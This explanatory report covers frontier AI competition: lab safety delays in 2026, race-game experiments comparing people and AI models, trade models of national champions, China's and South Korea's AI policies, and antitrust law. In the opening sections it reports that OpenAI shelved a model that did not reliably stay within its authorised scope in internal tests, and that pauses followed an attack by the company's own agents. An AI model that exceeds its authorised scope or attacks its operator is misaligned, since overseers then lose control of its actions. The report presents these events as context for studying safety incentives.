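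OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after that report.

Other companies also delayed work. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks in August. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

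After Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would do the same. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then been working together on safety for several weeks, though OpenAI's policy chief gave no details. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, warned that such calls for safety could let the leading companies write the rules for everyone else and so keep their lead.

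#### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, gave Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because, he said, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

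By those figures, the delay matters much more in the domestic race. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over a domestic competitor, but only an eighth to a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over a Chinese developer. The delay also seems to go further than the promises of February 2026 required, since Anthropic did not have a long lead and apparently had no proof that all its rivals were careful.

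Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, argues that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when its safety work is finished. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new Fable and Mythos models in November.

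The same announcement suggests how much competition limits voluntary caution. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, but it wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic thinks the longer wait is right, competition may explain why it does not adopt it alone. However, Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment, and a company might start with a short wait even without competition.

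### Reading the companies' reasons

The table lists the competitors that appear in each company's public explanation.

| Date | Decision | Competitors mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements | Any frontier developer, as a reason |
| February 2026 | Anthropic narrows its commitment to pause | Other developers, as a reason |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses Astra work and some training | None |
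| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | None |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses its most capable models | Other laboratories, as a cost |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | None |
| September 2026 | Meta discloses its delay of a Muse model | None |
| September 2026 | Altman promises embedded evaluators | Anthropic, as an example to match |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next training run | American companies and Chinese models, as a cost |

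Both policies that weakened a commitment cite competitors as the reason. Companies that slowed down either did not mention competitors or mentioned them as a drawback of slowing down. This fits the claim that rivalry discourages caution, but companies have an interest in blaming others for a weaker promise and in presenting a delay as a sacrifice.

The pauses don't refute the claim either, because the models predict only that firms will be less careful with rivals than without them. OpenAI's August pauses followed an attack by its own agents, and a company that can expect lawsuits or investigations bears more of the risk it creates, which gives it a reason to pause. Without close rivals, the same companies might have paused for months instead of weeks.

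China comes up more often in political arguments than in the companies' own decisions. InfoCom reports that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because it would give China room to get ahead. Among the decisions in the table, Chinese models come up only in Anthropic's November delay, where they are described as further behind than American competitors' models.

### Experiments with people and AI models

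Laboratory games let researchers change one factor at a time, which company records do not. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models playing a simple development race with people in an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. In each round, every player chooses either safe development, which moves it forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves it forward 1.5 steps and gives a higher immediate payoff. A race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player furthest ahead wins a prize of 100, and tied leaders split it.

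Only a winner risks a setback, which wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Suppose two players race for nine rounds with a maximum of 90 per cent. If both are always safe, each gets 59. If one chooses unsafe development once and the other is always safe, the first finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. It then has a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so it gets about 99 on average. If both are always unsafe, each gets about 7 on average.

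The game builds on a simulation in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which players copy successful strategies. When the prize is large and close, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, two players would be better off if both were safe once the risk of a setback exceeds 33 per cent. But the simulated players mostly choose unsafe development until the risk passes 78 per cent. The same calculation for five players raises that threshold to about 94 per cent, so a larger group can be expected to choose unsafe development over a wider range of risk.

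#### What the players did

The 341 people in Domingos and Han's experiment chose unsafe development in 56 per cent of their first five rounds. A simulation of the same game predicted unsafe choices 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. People's choices did not clearly differ between those two levels. They were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so and when they were behind, much like the runner-up in Armstrong's model, which skimps on safety to catch up. Because everyone played in pairs, the experiment cannot show what happens when the number of competitors changes.

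Over the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two OpenAI models.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% | 21.9% |
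| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Adding players did not steadily increase unsafe choices. Both models chose unsafe development most often with four players, though the differences were small for GPT-5.4-nano. That model had chosen unsafe development only 54 per cent of the time in pairs, but that figure covers just the first five rounds and comes from a separate set of races.

Pham and colleagues do not attribute these results to group size, because larger groups also had longer instructions and different payoffs. When everyone is safe, each player earns 1 per round in a pair but loses 0.2 per round in a group of five. The prize also splits more ways after a tie. In the nine-round example, one unsafe round raises a player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99 in a pair, and from about 18 to about 90 in a group of five. Players in a larger group therefore gain more from cutting corners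 once, whatever they think about having more rivals.

The AI players' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the players. Across the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, describing a player as a very risk-seeking company executive instead of a very cautious one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any difference between group sizes in the table. In a separate test, another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 per cent of the time. The AI players' choices are therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to incentives.

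The game also leaves out the central danger in a frontier race, which is that one player's risk-taking can harm others. In the game, a setback harms only the player that took the risk, and a player that cuts corners and loses faces no danger at all.

### Comparisons that could isolate the number of firms

The companies all operate in a country with several frontier laboratories and a foreign rival some months behind, so none of them is an example of a company without domestic competitors. There were also security incidents, stock market listings and changes in political pressure during the same months. Any of these could explain a pause, and the companies' own statements are not enough to tell their effects apart.

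A better experiment would randomly assign people to races with one, two, three or five players. The prize, the payoff from safe work and the instructions would stay the same, and a disaster would cost every player their earnings. The one-player group would show how much corner-cutting comes from impatience rather than rivalry. Adding a competitor from another team, and varying how far behind it is, would test whether a foreign rival changes the effect of domestic ones. Even then, players risking small sums might behave differently from executives.

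A regulator could record how long each laboratory tests a model before release, how much compute it spends on safety, and how often it waives its own rules. If two laboratories merged, researchers could use these records to check whether the remaining domestic competitors became more careful relative to foreign laboratories, which would face the same changes in technology but no merger at home. The merged company would be a poor test because it would also gain staff and compute. There are so few frontier laboratories that one merger would give researchers only a few observations, and a security incident in the same month could distort the comparison.

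## Whether one firm or several makes a country stronger

A government that backs a national champion usually wants higher profits from foreign customers or faster progress at the country's best laboratory. Economists have modelled the profits since the early 1980s, and in their simplest model two home firms together earn more than one. The effect on progress is harder to model because it depends on how well one large organisation would use the computing power of several smaller ones.

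### Profits from a foreign market

Suppose one foreign firm and one or more home firms sell the same product in a third country. The price is 100 minus the total number of units sold, and production costs nothing. Each firm chooses how many units to sell and takes the other firms' sales as given, which economists call quantity competition or Cournot competition. A firm earns the most by selling half the difference between 100 and its rivals' total sales, so if they sell 40 units, it sells 30.

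With n home firms, every firm sells 100/(n + 2) units at a price of 100/(n + 2). The home firms together earn 10,000n/(n + 2)², where 10,000 is the square of 100, the price at which sales fall to zero.

| Home firms | Units sold by each firm | Price | Total home profit | Share of 10,000 | Foreign firm's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 11.1% | 1,111 |
| Two | 25 | 25 | 1,250 | 12.5% | 625 |
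| Three | 20 | 20 | 1,200 | 12.0% | 400 |
| Four | 16.7 | 16.7 | 1,111 | 11.1% | 278 |
| Five | 14.3 | 14.3 | 1,020 | 10.2% | 204 |

A second home firm helps because it commits the country to selling more. The home country would do best to sell 50 units, since the foreign firm would then cut its sales from 33.3 to 25. The foreign firm would have no reason to believe a single home firm that promised to sell 50, because once the foreign firm had cut back to 25, the home firm could earn 1,406 by selling 37.5, more than the 1,250 it would earn by selling 50. Two home firms sell 50 between them without any promise, because each ignores the sales it takes from the other.

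With three home firms, the same rivalry becomes too strong. Together they sell 60 units, but the foreign firm's sales fall by only 5 more, and the price drops to 20. Each new firm takes much of its revenue from the other home firms, and the country gains nothing from that part.

James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985) that a subsidy can give a single firm the same commitment. If the government pays a champion 25 for every unit it sells, the champion's best choice is to sell 50, and the foreign firm again cuts back to 25. The champion earns 2,500, of which 1,250 comes from taxpayers, so the country gains 1,250. Two unsubsidised firms would together earn the same 1,250 without the government spending public money or having to estimate demand.

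Avinash Dixit (1984), in *International Trade Policy for Oligopolistic Industries*, modeled several firms on each side and found that the case for a subsidy weakens as the number of home firms grows. In the example, the best subsidy is zero with two home firms. With three, the government does better to tax exports by about 8 a unit, which cuts the home firms' total sales from 60 to 50.

The best number of home firms also depends on how many foreign firms they face. In this model, it is always one more than the number of foreign firms. Against three foreign firms, a single champion earns 400, while four home firms earn 625 in total.

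#### Mergers and retaliation

Merging two home firms into a champion would lower home profit from 1,250 to 1,111 and raise the foreign firm's profit from 625 to 1,111. Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds found in *Losses from Horizontal Merger* (1983) that mergers in this kind of market usually lose money for the firms that merge. The merged firm cuts its sales to raise the price, and its rivals respond by selling more. With linear demand and constant costs, a merger pays only if it includes at least 80 per cent of the firms. In the table, merging four home firms into one just breaks even when there is one foreign firm.

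A merger that lowered costs could change that. If each unit cost 20 to make and buyers would pay up to 120, the profits in the table would stay the same. Two merged home firms would then recover their loss if the merger cut their unit cost to about 17. The model also leaves out home customers, who would face higher prices after a merger. Merger law accounts for that effect separately.

The other government can make the same choice. The table shows total home profit and then total foreign profit.

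| | One foreign firm | Two foreign firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One home firm** | 1,111, 1,111 | 625, 1,250 |
| **Two home firms** | 1,250, 625 | 800, 800 |

Each country does better with two firms whatever the other does, but if both have two, each earns 800 instead of the 1,111 it would earn if both had one. Subsidies lead to the same result. If each government chooses the best subsidy for its champion given the other's, both pay 20 a unit and each country again ends up with 800. Spencer and Brander reached a similar conclusion about research subsidies in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*. Each country has a reason to pay them, but the producing countries are jointly worse off when all of them do. Customers in the third country gain from the lower prices.

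#### If firms compete on price

All these results depend on firms choosing quantities. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman (1986), in *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy under Oligopoly*, showed that if firms choose prices instead, a government usually does better to tax exports than to subsidise them. A tax makes the home firm charge more, the foreign firm raises its price too, and both earn more. Schroeder and Tremblay (2015), in *A Reappraisal of Strategic Trade Policy*, call this pair of results the conventional wisdom, and Bian, Head and Orr trace the benefit of subsidies to the assumption that firms choose quantities.

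Price competition also makes a home merger more attractive. Suppose two home firms and one foreign firm sell similar but not identical products. Each firm's sales equal 100 minus twice its own price plus half of each rival's price. Competing separately, all three charge 33.3 and earn 2,222. If the home firms merge and keep both products, they raise their prices to 39.1 and the foreign firm raises its price to 34.8. Home profit rises by 3 per cent, from 4,444 to 4,594, but the foreign firm's profit rises by 9 per cent, so the merger still helps the rival more than the champion.

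AI companies compete on both quantity and price. They decide years ahead how much data-centre capacity to build, and David Kreps and José Scheinkman (1983) showed that firms which build capacity first and set prices later can reach the same outcome as firms that choose quantities. But AI companies also change their prices often, and a company with spare capacity can undercut its rivals. The argument for several home firms is probably stronger while computing power is scarce.

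#### The same commitment in a safety race

Suppose every unit sold by any firm does expected harm to the home country, and firms ignore this harm just as two home firms ignore the profit they take from each other when they sell more. Going from one home firm to two raises total sales from 66.7 units to 75. If the harm is 10 a unit, the country does better with two firms, since its profit after harm is 500, against 444 with one. If the harm is 20 a unit, it does better with one firm, losing 222 instead of 250. One firm becomes better than two when the harm exceeds 16.7 a unit, which is half the price that a single champion would get.

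The example also assumes that the foreign firm cuts back when the home country's firms expand their efforts. That makes sense for sales, since extra units lower the price for everyone. But a foreign laboratory could respond to faster research by speeding up its own, and the second home firm would then add danger without winning much business. A common rule on research could limit that danger while still letting firms compete for sales.

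### Pooled compute or several approaches

Separate laboratories repeat much of each other's work because they keep most results secret. Each trains its own large models, runs many of the same experiments and learns from the same failed ideas. A pooled project could do this work once and put the compute it saved into new experiments.

Under the square-root rule in Gan's calibration, pooling three equal laboratories makes research about 1.7 times as fast, so work that took one laboratory 12 months would take 6.9. The leader gains less if the laboratories are unequal. If it already has half of the total compute, pooling makes its research only 1.4 times as fast.

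The calculation treats research as a fixed amount of work, but some progress depends on someone finding the right idea. Suppose each of the three laboratories has the same constant chance of a breakthrough every month, independent of the others, and would take 12 months on average to make one. The first breakthrough would then come after 4 months on average. One pooled project working 1.7 times as fast as a single laboratory would take 6.9 months on average.

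Most research mixes predictable work with luck. If luck is independent across laboratories, pooling is faster unless luck accounts for more than about 63 per cent of the 12 months. Laboratories that read the same papers and hire from each other probably try similar ideas, which makes their luck less independent and favours pooling. A pooled project could also run several teams on different ideas, as the Manhattan Project did when it tried several ways of making bomb material at once. But its managers would have to keep funding approaches they did not believe in, while an independent company can try an idea that every other company has rejected.

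#### Management

Research speed also depends on how well a laboratory chooses its projects, cleans its data and keeps its best people. Suppose management makes a laboratory between 0.5 and 1.5 times as productive as the average, with every level equally likely. The best of three laboratories would then be 1.25 times as productive as the average. A pooled project with average management would still be about 1.4 times as fast as the best separate laboratory (1.73/1.25). But the gain would disappear if the pooled project were 28 per cent less productive than an average laboratory, perhaps because it had to satisfy several ministries.

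A government could put the best laboratory's managers in charge of the pooled project and keep the whole gain at first, but it would later find it harder to tell whether they were still doing well. Investors, customers and staff can compare competing laboratories and leave a bad one. A single national project can be compared only with foreign laboratories, and its managers can blame any shortfall on those laboratories' larger budgets.

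### Evidence on competition and innovation

The most influential study of whether competition makes firms innovate more is *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom, Richard Blundell and colleagues. They followed about 300 British listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profit margins were. To check that competition was affecting innovation and not the other way round, they used changes in competition caused by policy, such as privatisations and the European single market.

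Innovation was highest at a middle level of competition, where profits were roughly 5 per cent of sales. Aghion and colleagues explain this with two opposite effects. More competition leads firms that are level with each other to innovate more in order to escape it. It also discourages firms that are far behind, because they gain less from catching up if they would then face strong competition. Philippe Aghion, Stefan Bechtold and colleagues later tested the idea in laboratory games in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*. Competition raised research spending by players who were level and lowered it for those who were behind.

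The leading American AI laboratories are close together, so the theory suggests that merging them would weaken their reason to innovate. But innovation does not peak at a middle level of competition in every country. Aamir Hashmi (2013) ran the same test on American manufacturers and found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased. Patents are also a poor measure of innovation in AI, because firms keep many discoveries secret.

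*Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015), another paper by Aghion and colleagues, addresses the choice between one champion and several more directly. Among medium and large Chinese companies from 1998 to 2007, state support did more for productivity in competitive industries, and also when officials spread it across many firms instead of concentrating it on a few. These companies made ordinary manufactured goods. Spreading support may work less well in AI, where each developer needs a very large amount of compute to train a competitive model.

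#### Japan's exporters

The evidence on exports comes mostly from Japan. Sakakibara and Porter (2001), in *Competing At Home To Win Abroad*, measured rivalry in many Japanese industries by how much firms' market shares changed. Industries with more rivalry at home had larger shares of world exports, especially if they spent heavily on research. Industries with trade protection tended to have weaker exports. The result on rivalry is consistent with both the commitment model and the claim that rivalry forces firms to improve, so it doesn't favor either explanation.

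Changing market shares are an imperfect sign of rivalry. Two firms that cut prices every month but stay at 60 and 40 per cent of the market would count as barely competing by this measure. *Market Share Instability, Concentration, and Trade in Japanese Industries* (2005) used Sakakibara and Porter's data, corrected what its author saw as empirical problems, and reported results that contradicted their conclusions. It found that pressure from outside an industry explained domestic rivalry in Japan better than the industry's own characteristics did. Exports could therefore be increasing rivalry at home, as well as rivalry increasing exports.

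*Domestic Competitive Position and Export Strategy of Japanese Manufacturing Firms*, which covers 1971 to 1985, finds that firms with medium market shares tended to export a larger part of their output than either the leaders or the smallest firms in the same industry. A government that picked the market leader as its champion would often have chosen a firm that relied more on the domestic market than some of its smaller rivals did.

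Porter and Sakakibara (2004) point out in *Competition in Japan* that Japan had many policies that limited competition but applied them only to some industries. Japan's experience therefore does not show that the state can manage competition successfully across a whole economy.

### China's national team

In November 2017, China's science ministry chose Baidu to lead a national AI platform for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The Chinese press called the four companies the national team. The ministry added SenseTime, for computer vision, in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019, including Huawei and Xiaomi.

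The team divided up work and was not a plan for a single champion. No company had to merge, and firms outside the team could enter the same fields. The ministry also chose the fields before anyone knew that large language models would matter most. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's models, had appeared only five months earlier.

DeepSeek came from outside the team. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best released model on several tests, and published its weights. Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun were also outside the team, as was Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University.

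Five of the twelve prominent Chinese developers in 2026 were on the national team by 2019: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi. ByteDance, Meituan and five newer firms were not. The state did not choose badly, but limiting the field to the national team would have excluded more than half of today's prominent developers.

The new firms succeeded with help from the state. Local governments invested in Z.ai, for example, and several cities compete to attract AI companies. *Industrial Policy and Competition* reports a similar pattern, in which state support did more good when officials spread it widely.

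The third-market model gives a rough idea of how having so many firms affects profits. Suppose three American and twelve Chinese firms sell the same product abroad. The Chinese firms together earn 469 on the scale used above. Four Chinese firms would earn the most, 625, and a single champion would earn 400. The American firms together earn 117, compared with 469 if they faced four Chinese firms. If real markets worked like this, competition among so many Chinese firms would hurt American companies much more than Chinese ones.

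Scarce chips weaken the case for having so many developers. If China's twelve developers had equal amounts of compute, pooling it would make research about 3.5 times as fast under the square-root assumption, twice the speedup from pooling three laboratories. No one can say whether a pooled project in 2023 would have funded the kind of work that DeepSeek did. China's success with many firms also does not show how far a single programme would have got.

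### South Korea's contest

South Korea has tried something between one champion and open competition. Its government funds several teams, tests their models, and eliminates some in each round so that the survivors get more support. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the contest began in June 2025 to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models.

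| Round | Competing teams | Eliminated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud, NC AI | Naver Cloud, NC AI |
| August 2026 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif Technologies | Motif Technologies |
| February 2027 (planned) | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | One of the three |

Both rounds so far gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user ratings. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* reports that the science ministry removed Naver Cloud, an early favourite, because it had adapted existing foreign models instead of training its own from scratch. The government had planned to keep four teams but kept only three, so it opened an extra place. Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, declined to try for it, as did Naver and NC AI. An industry insider told Korea JoongAng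 Daily, in *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), that many companies saw limited returns for the risk.

Motif, a startup, took the place and had the best benchmark result in the next round, but the ministry still eliminated it. Its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

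The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that the ministry said Motif did less well on usability and practical application. The best and worst teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 in the expert reviews and 5 in the user ratings, so a large lead on the index added little to the final score. Motif asked for the detailed scores and objected to the result, but the third round is going ahead with the other three teams.

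The contest has the strengths and weaknesses of having several firms compete. A strong developer emerged that was not among the original five, and a government that chose one champion in 2025 would probably have missed it, but it was later eliminated. In 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, several academics said the state should find ways to keep using what eliminated teams had learned. The vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, also admitted that elimination had created a stigma for the companies that lost.

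The pressure to survive seems to make firms move quickly. LG had the lowest benchmark score in the second round. Eight weeks of further training produced K-EXAONE 2.5, which scored 74.6 on a test of office automation where the previous version had scored 16.9. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) connects the effort to that low benchmark score. In LG's own tests, the new model is about level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is not DeepSeek's most capable model, and behind Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on three of four. A company facing an evaluation has a reason to train for the tests, so the gain may overstate how much more useful the model has become.

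#### A larger project alongside the contest

In October 2026, the ministry announced a separate project to build a frontier model from March 2027. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion for training data. Companies that take part must raise matching private money. Ryu said the government had asked whether to give competing firms more chips or to pool everything, and that the contestants said reaching the frontier would require a project like the new one. Their answer is informative but not neutral, since they could receive the money.

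The square-root assumption separates the effect of the larger budget from the effect of pooling. The contest gives each firm about 1,000 chips. If the 10,000 new chips were no faster than the old ones, splitting them equally among three firms would give each about 3,333 and make its research about 1.8 times as fast as now. One project with all 10,000 would be about 3.2 times as fast, so the extra spending and the pooling would contribute about equally. Vera Rubin chips are newer and faster, so in practice the spending would contribute more.

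The government had first planned to give the new project to the contest's two winners. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that giving them ten times as many chips might look like favouritism. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that the ministry therefore chose an open tender and decided to buy shares instead of giving grants, so that the public could share in any profits. An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, still warned that a company with about 16 trillion won of public and private capital could gain a monopoly. *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that single firms, groups of firms and specially created companies can bid.

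Two experts doubted that Korea needs both the frontier project and the contest. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University said that if the frontier project succeeds, companies and public bodies will prefer its model to those from the contest. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to avoid paying twice for the same datasets. The ministry says the contest will now concentrate on models for industry and public services, where a smaller and cheaper model may be good enough.

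About 83 per cent of the state's money for the new frontier project would buy Nvidia chips. Korea would still keep whatever its developers earned with them, but Nvidia has a very strong position in its market. In the third-market model, where production costs nothing, a subsidy moves profit from the foreign rival to the home firm. If a powerful supplier can raise its price when demand grows, some of that profit goes to the supplier instead. *Rent shifting export subsidies* (1999) examines whether subsidies for an industry that depends on imported parts benefit the firms that receive them or their foreign suppliers, using Korean electronics firms that bought Japanese parts as its example.

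#### Where Korea's models stand

Korean developers were still far from the frontier on 2 December, according to the Artificial Analysis index scores in IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*.

| Developer and model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 66 |
| Upstage, Solar Pro 4 | 14 |
| KT, Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro | 11 |
| SK Telecom, A.X-K2 | 9 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE | 8 |

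These scores come from a newer version of the index, so they are not directly comparable with the 35 that SK Telecom's model scored in August. The best listed Korean model has about a fifth of the leader's score, while the contest's target was 95 per cent of the leader's performance. Index points do not measure performance in equal steps, and Motif's model is missing from the new ranking, so the real gap could be somewhat smaller.

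South Korea is also giving its developers protected customers. The three operators of a free public AI service due on 15 December must each get at least half of their usage from their own Korean models and at least 30 per cent from other Korean firms' models. The government will not pay for any foreign models they use. Kakao, which failed to enter the contest, leads one of the three groups running the service. These rules give Korean developers revenue and feedback. But Sakakibara and Porter found that protected Japanese industries exported less, which is a reason to doubt that the protection will help these models sell abroad.

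The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The ministry expects to choose the contest's two finalists and the recipient of the frontier investment in February. The finalists will get the first offer of a place in the frontier project. If both accept, Korea will have pooled its strongest surviving teams after making them compete for two years. If they stay out, the country will have one project with 10,000 chips and two firms with about 1,000 each, and the project would effectively be a national champion.

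## Antitrust law, mergers and safety agreements

Competition law constrains a government that wants fewer or slower domestic laboratories. Merger law governs whether two laboratories may become one firm, and cartel law whether separate laboratories may agree on safety standards or pace. Legislators wrote both to protect customers from companies that stop competing, and neither leaves much room for arguments about catastrophe or a foreign rival.

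### When rival laboratories may merge

In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act bans any acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" in some American market. The Justice Department (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce it. They usually start by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding up the squares. Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, they presume that a merger is illegal if it raises this total by more than 100 and leaves either the total above 1,800 or the merged firm with more than 30 per cent of the market.

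Suppose four laboratories have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market. The squares of their shares total 3,000, and a merger of the two smallest would raise that total by 400 (2 × 20 × 10), so even that merger would be presumptively illegal. The result depends heavily on how the agencies define the market. Across all developers of AI models, the supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence* measured a total of about 490, and a merger of two firms with 5 per cent each would add only 50. The merging firms would argue for this wide market, and the agencies would probably argue for a narrow one that includes only the most capable models.

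Under US merger law, a Chinese developer counts as a competitor if American customers could switch to its models. But a merger that harms American customers is still unlawful even if it would help the merged firm win abroad. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), where two local banks said they needed to merge to compete with larger New York banks for big loans. The Court reasoned that if a benefit in one market could excuse harm in another, every firm in an industry could keep merging until it was as large as the leader.

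The FTC applied the same principle to a real national champion in 1997, when Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas and became the only American maker of large passenger jets. It allowed the merger because it judged that McDonnell Douglas could no longer compete for aircraft orders. The majority added that the agency had no discretion to approve an anticompetitive merger on the grounds that it might help American trade, and that only Congress could adopt such a policy.

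Keeping Chinese AI out of the country makes it harder to back a champion against it. A foreign firm that cannot sell to American customers does not restrain the champion's prices, so the champion loses its best legal argument for merging.

The safety argument fits the law just as badly. In the models where having fewer laboratories is safer, the main reason is that they develop AI more slowly, and the agencies treat slower innovation as a harm. If two laboratories promised to slow down after merging, the agencies could use that promise as evidence against the merger.

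A firm close to collapse has a separate defence. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), it must show a grave probability of failure and little or no prospect of rescue through bankruptcy. Losses alone are not enough. It must also have looked properly for a buyer that would harm competition less. In 2025 and 2026 the FTC pressed a struggling Ohio hospital, Fairfield Medical Center, to search for such a buyer, and it ended up with one that had no hospital in the area. A laboratory that loses money but can still raise more from investors would not qualify.

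#### Politics and the states

Enforcers can still take a foreign rival into account informally, by choosing not to sue or by settling. The DOJ sued in January 2025 to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment, and settled that June. Axios reported that American intelligence officials had urged the settlement because the merged company would compete better with China's Huawei. Several states then contested the settlement in court.

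The National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* (2026) explains that a US state's attorney general can sue to block a merger that may affect the state's residents, whatever federal officials decide. President Trump's administration could therefore support a merger that creates a national AI champion, and a state could still challenge it in court. Democrats, who are more likely to bring such a case, won five more attorney general offices in the November elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

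#### Siemens and Alstom

The European Commission reviews large mergers and can block them without going to court. It must block a merger that would "significantly impede effective competition", especially by creating or strengthening a dominant firm. Under the merger regulation, it must consider competition from firms outside the EU as well as inside it.

The best-known test of the champion argument came in 2019, when the European Commission blocked a merger between the train and signalling businesses of Germany's Siemens and France's Alstom. The companies had pointed to CRRC, the world's largest train maker, which China had created in 2015 by merging its two big train makers. But CRRC earned most of its revenue in China, where foreign firms had little chance to compete. The Commission found that Chinese suppliers had never bid for a signalling contract in Europe and were very unlikely to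 compete there in very fast trains in the foreseeable future. It concluded that the merger would immediately leave European railways with fewer suppliers and higher prices.

The French and German governments responded with a joint manifesto. They wanted the merger guidelines to give more weight to global competition, and suggested letting the EU's member governments overrule the Commission in some cases. Member governments did not get that power. Alstom grew anyway by buying the train business of Canada's Bombardier in 2021. The Commission allowed the purchase after Alstom agreed to sell some factories and products.

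As the case shows, a competition authority looks for a foreign rival that already restrains prices at home or soon will, while a government backing a champion worries about one that might dominate in ten or twenty years. Chinese AI models reach customers much faster than Chinese trains do, because anyone can download an open model. AI firms could therefore point to stronger foreign competition than Siemens and Alstom could.

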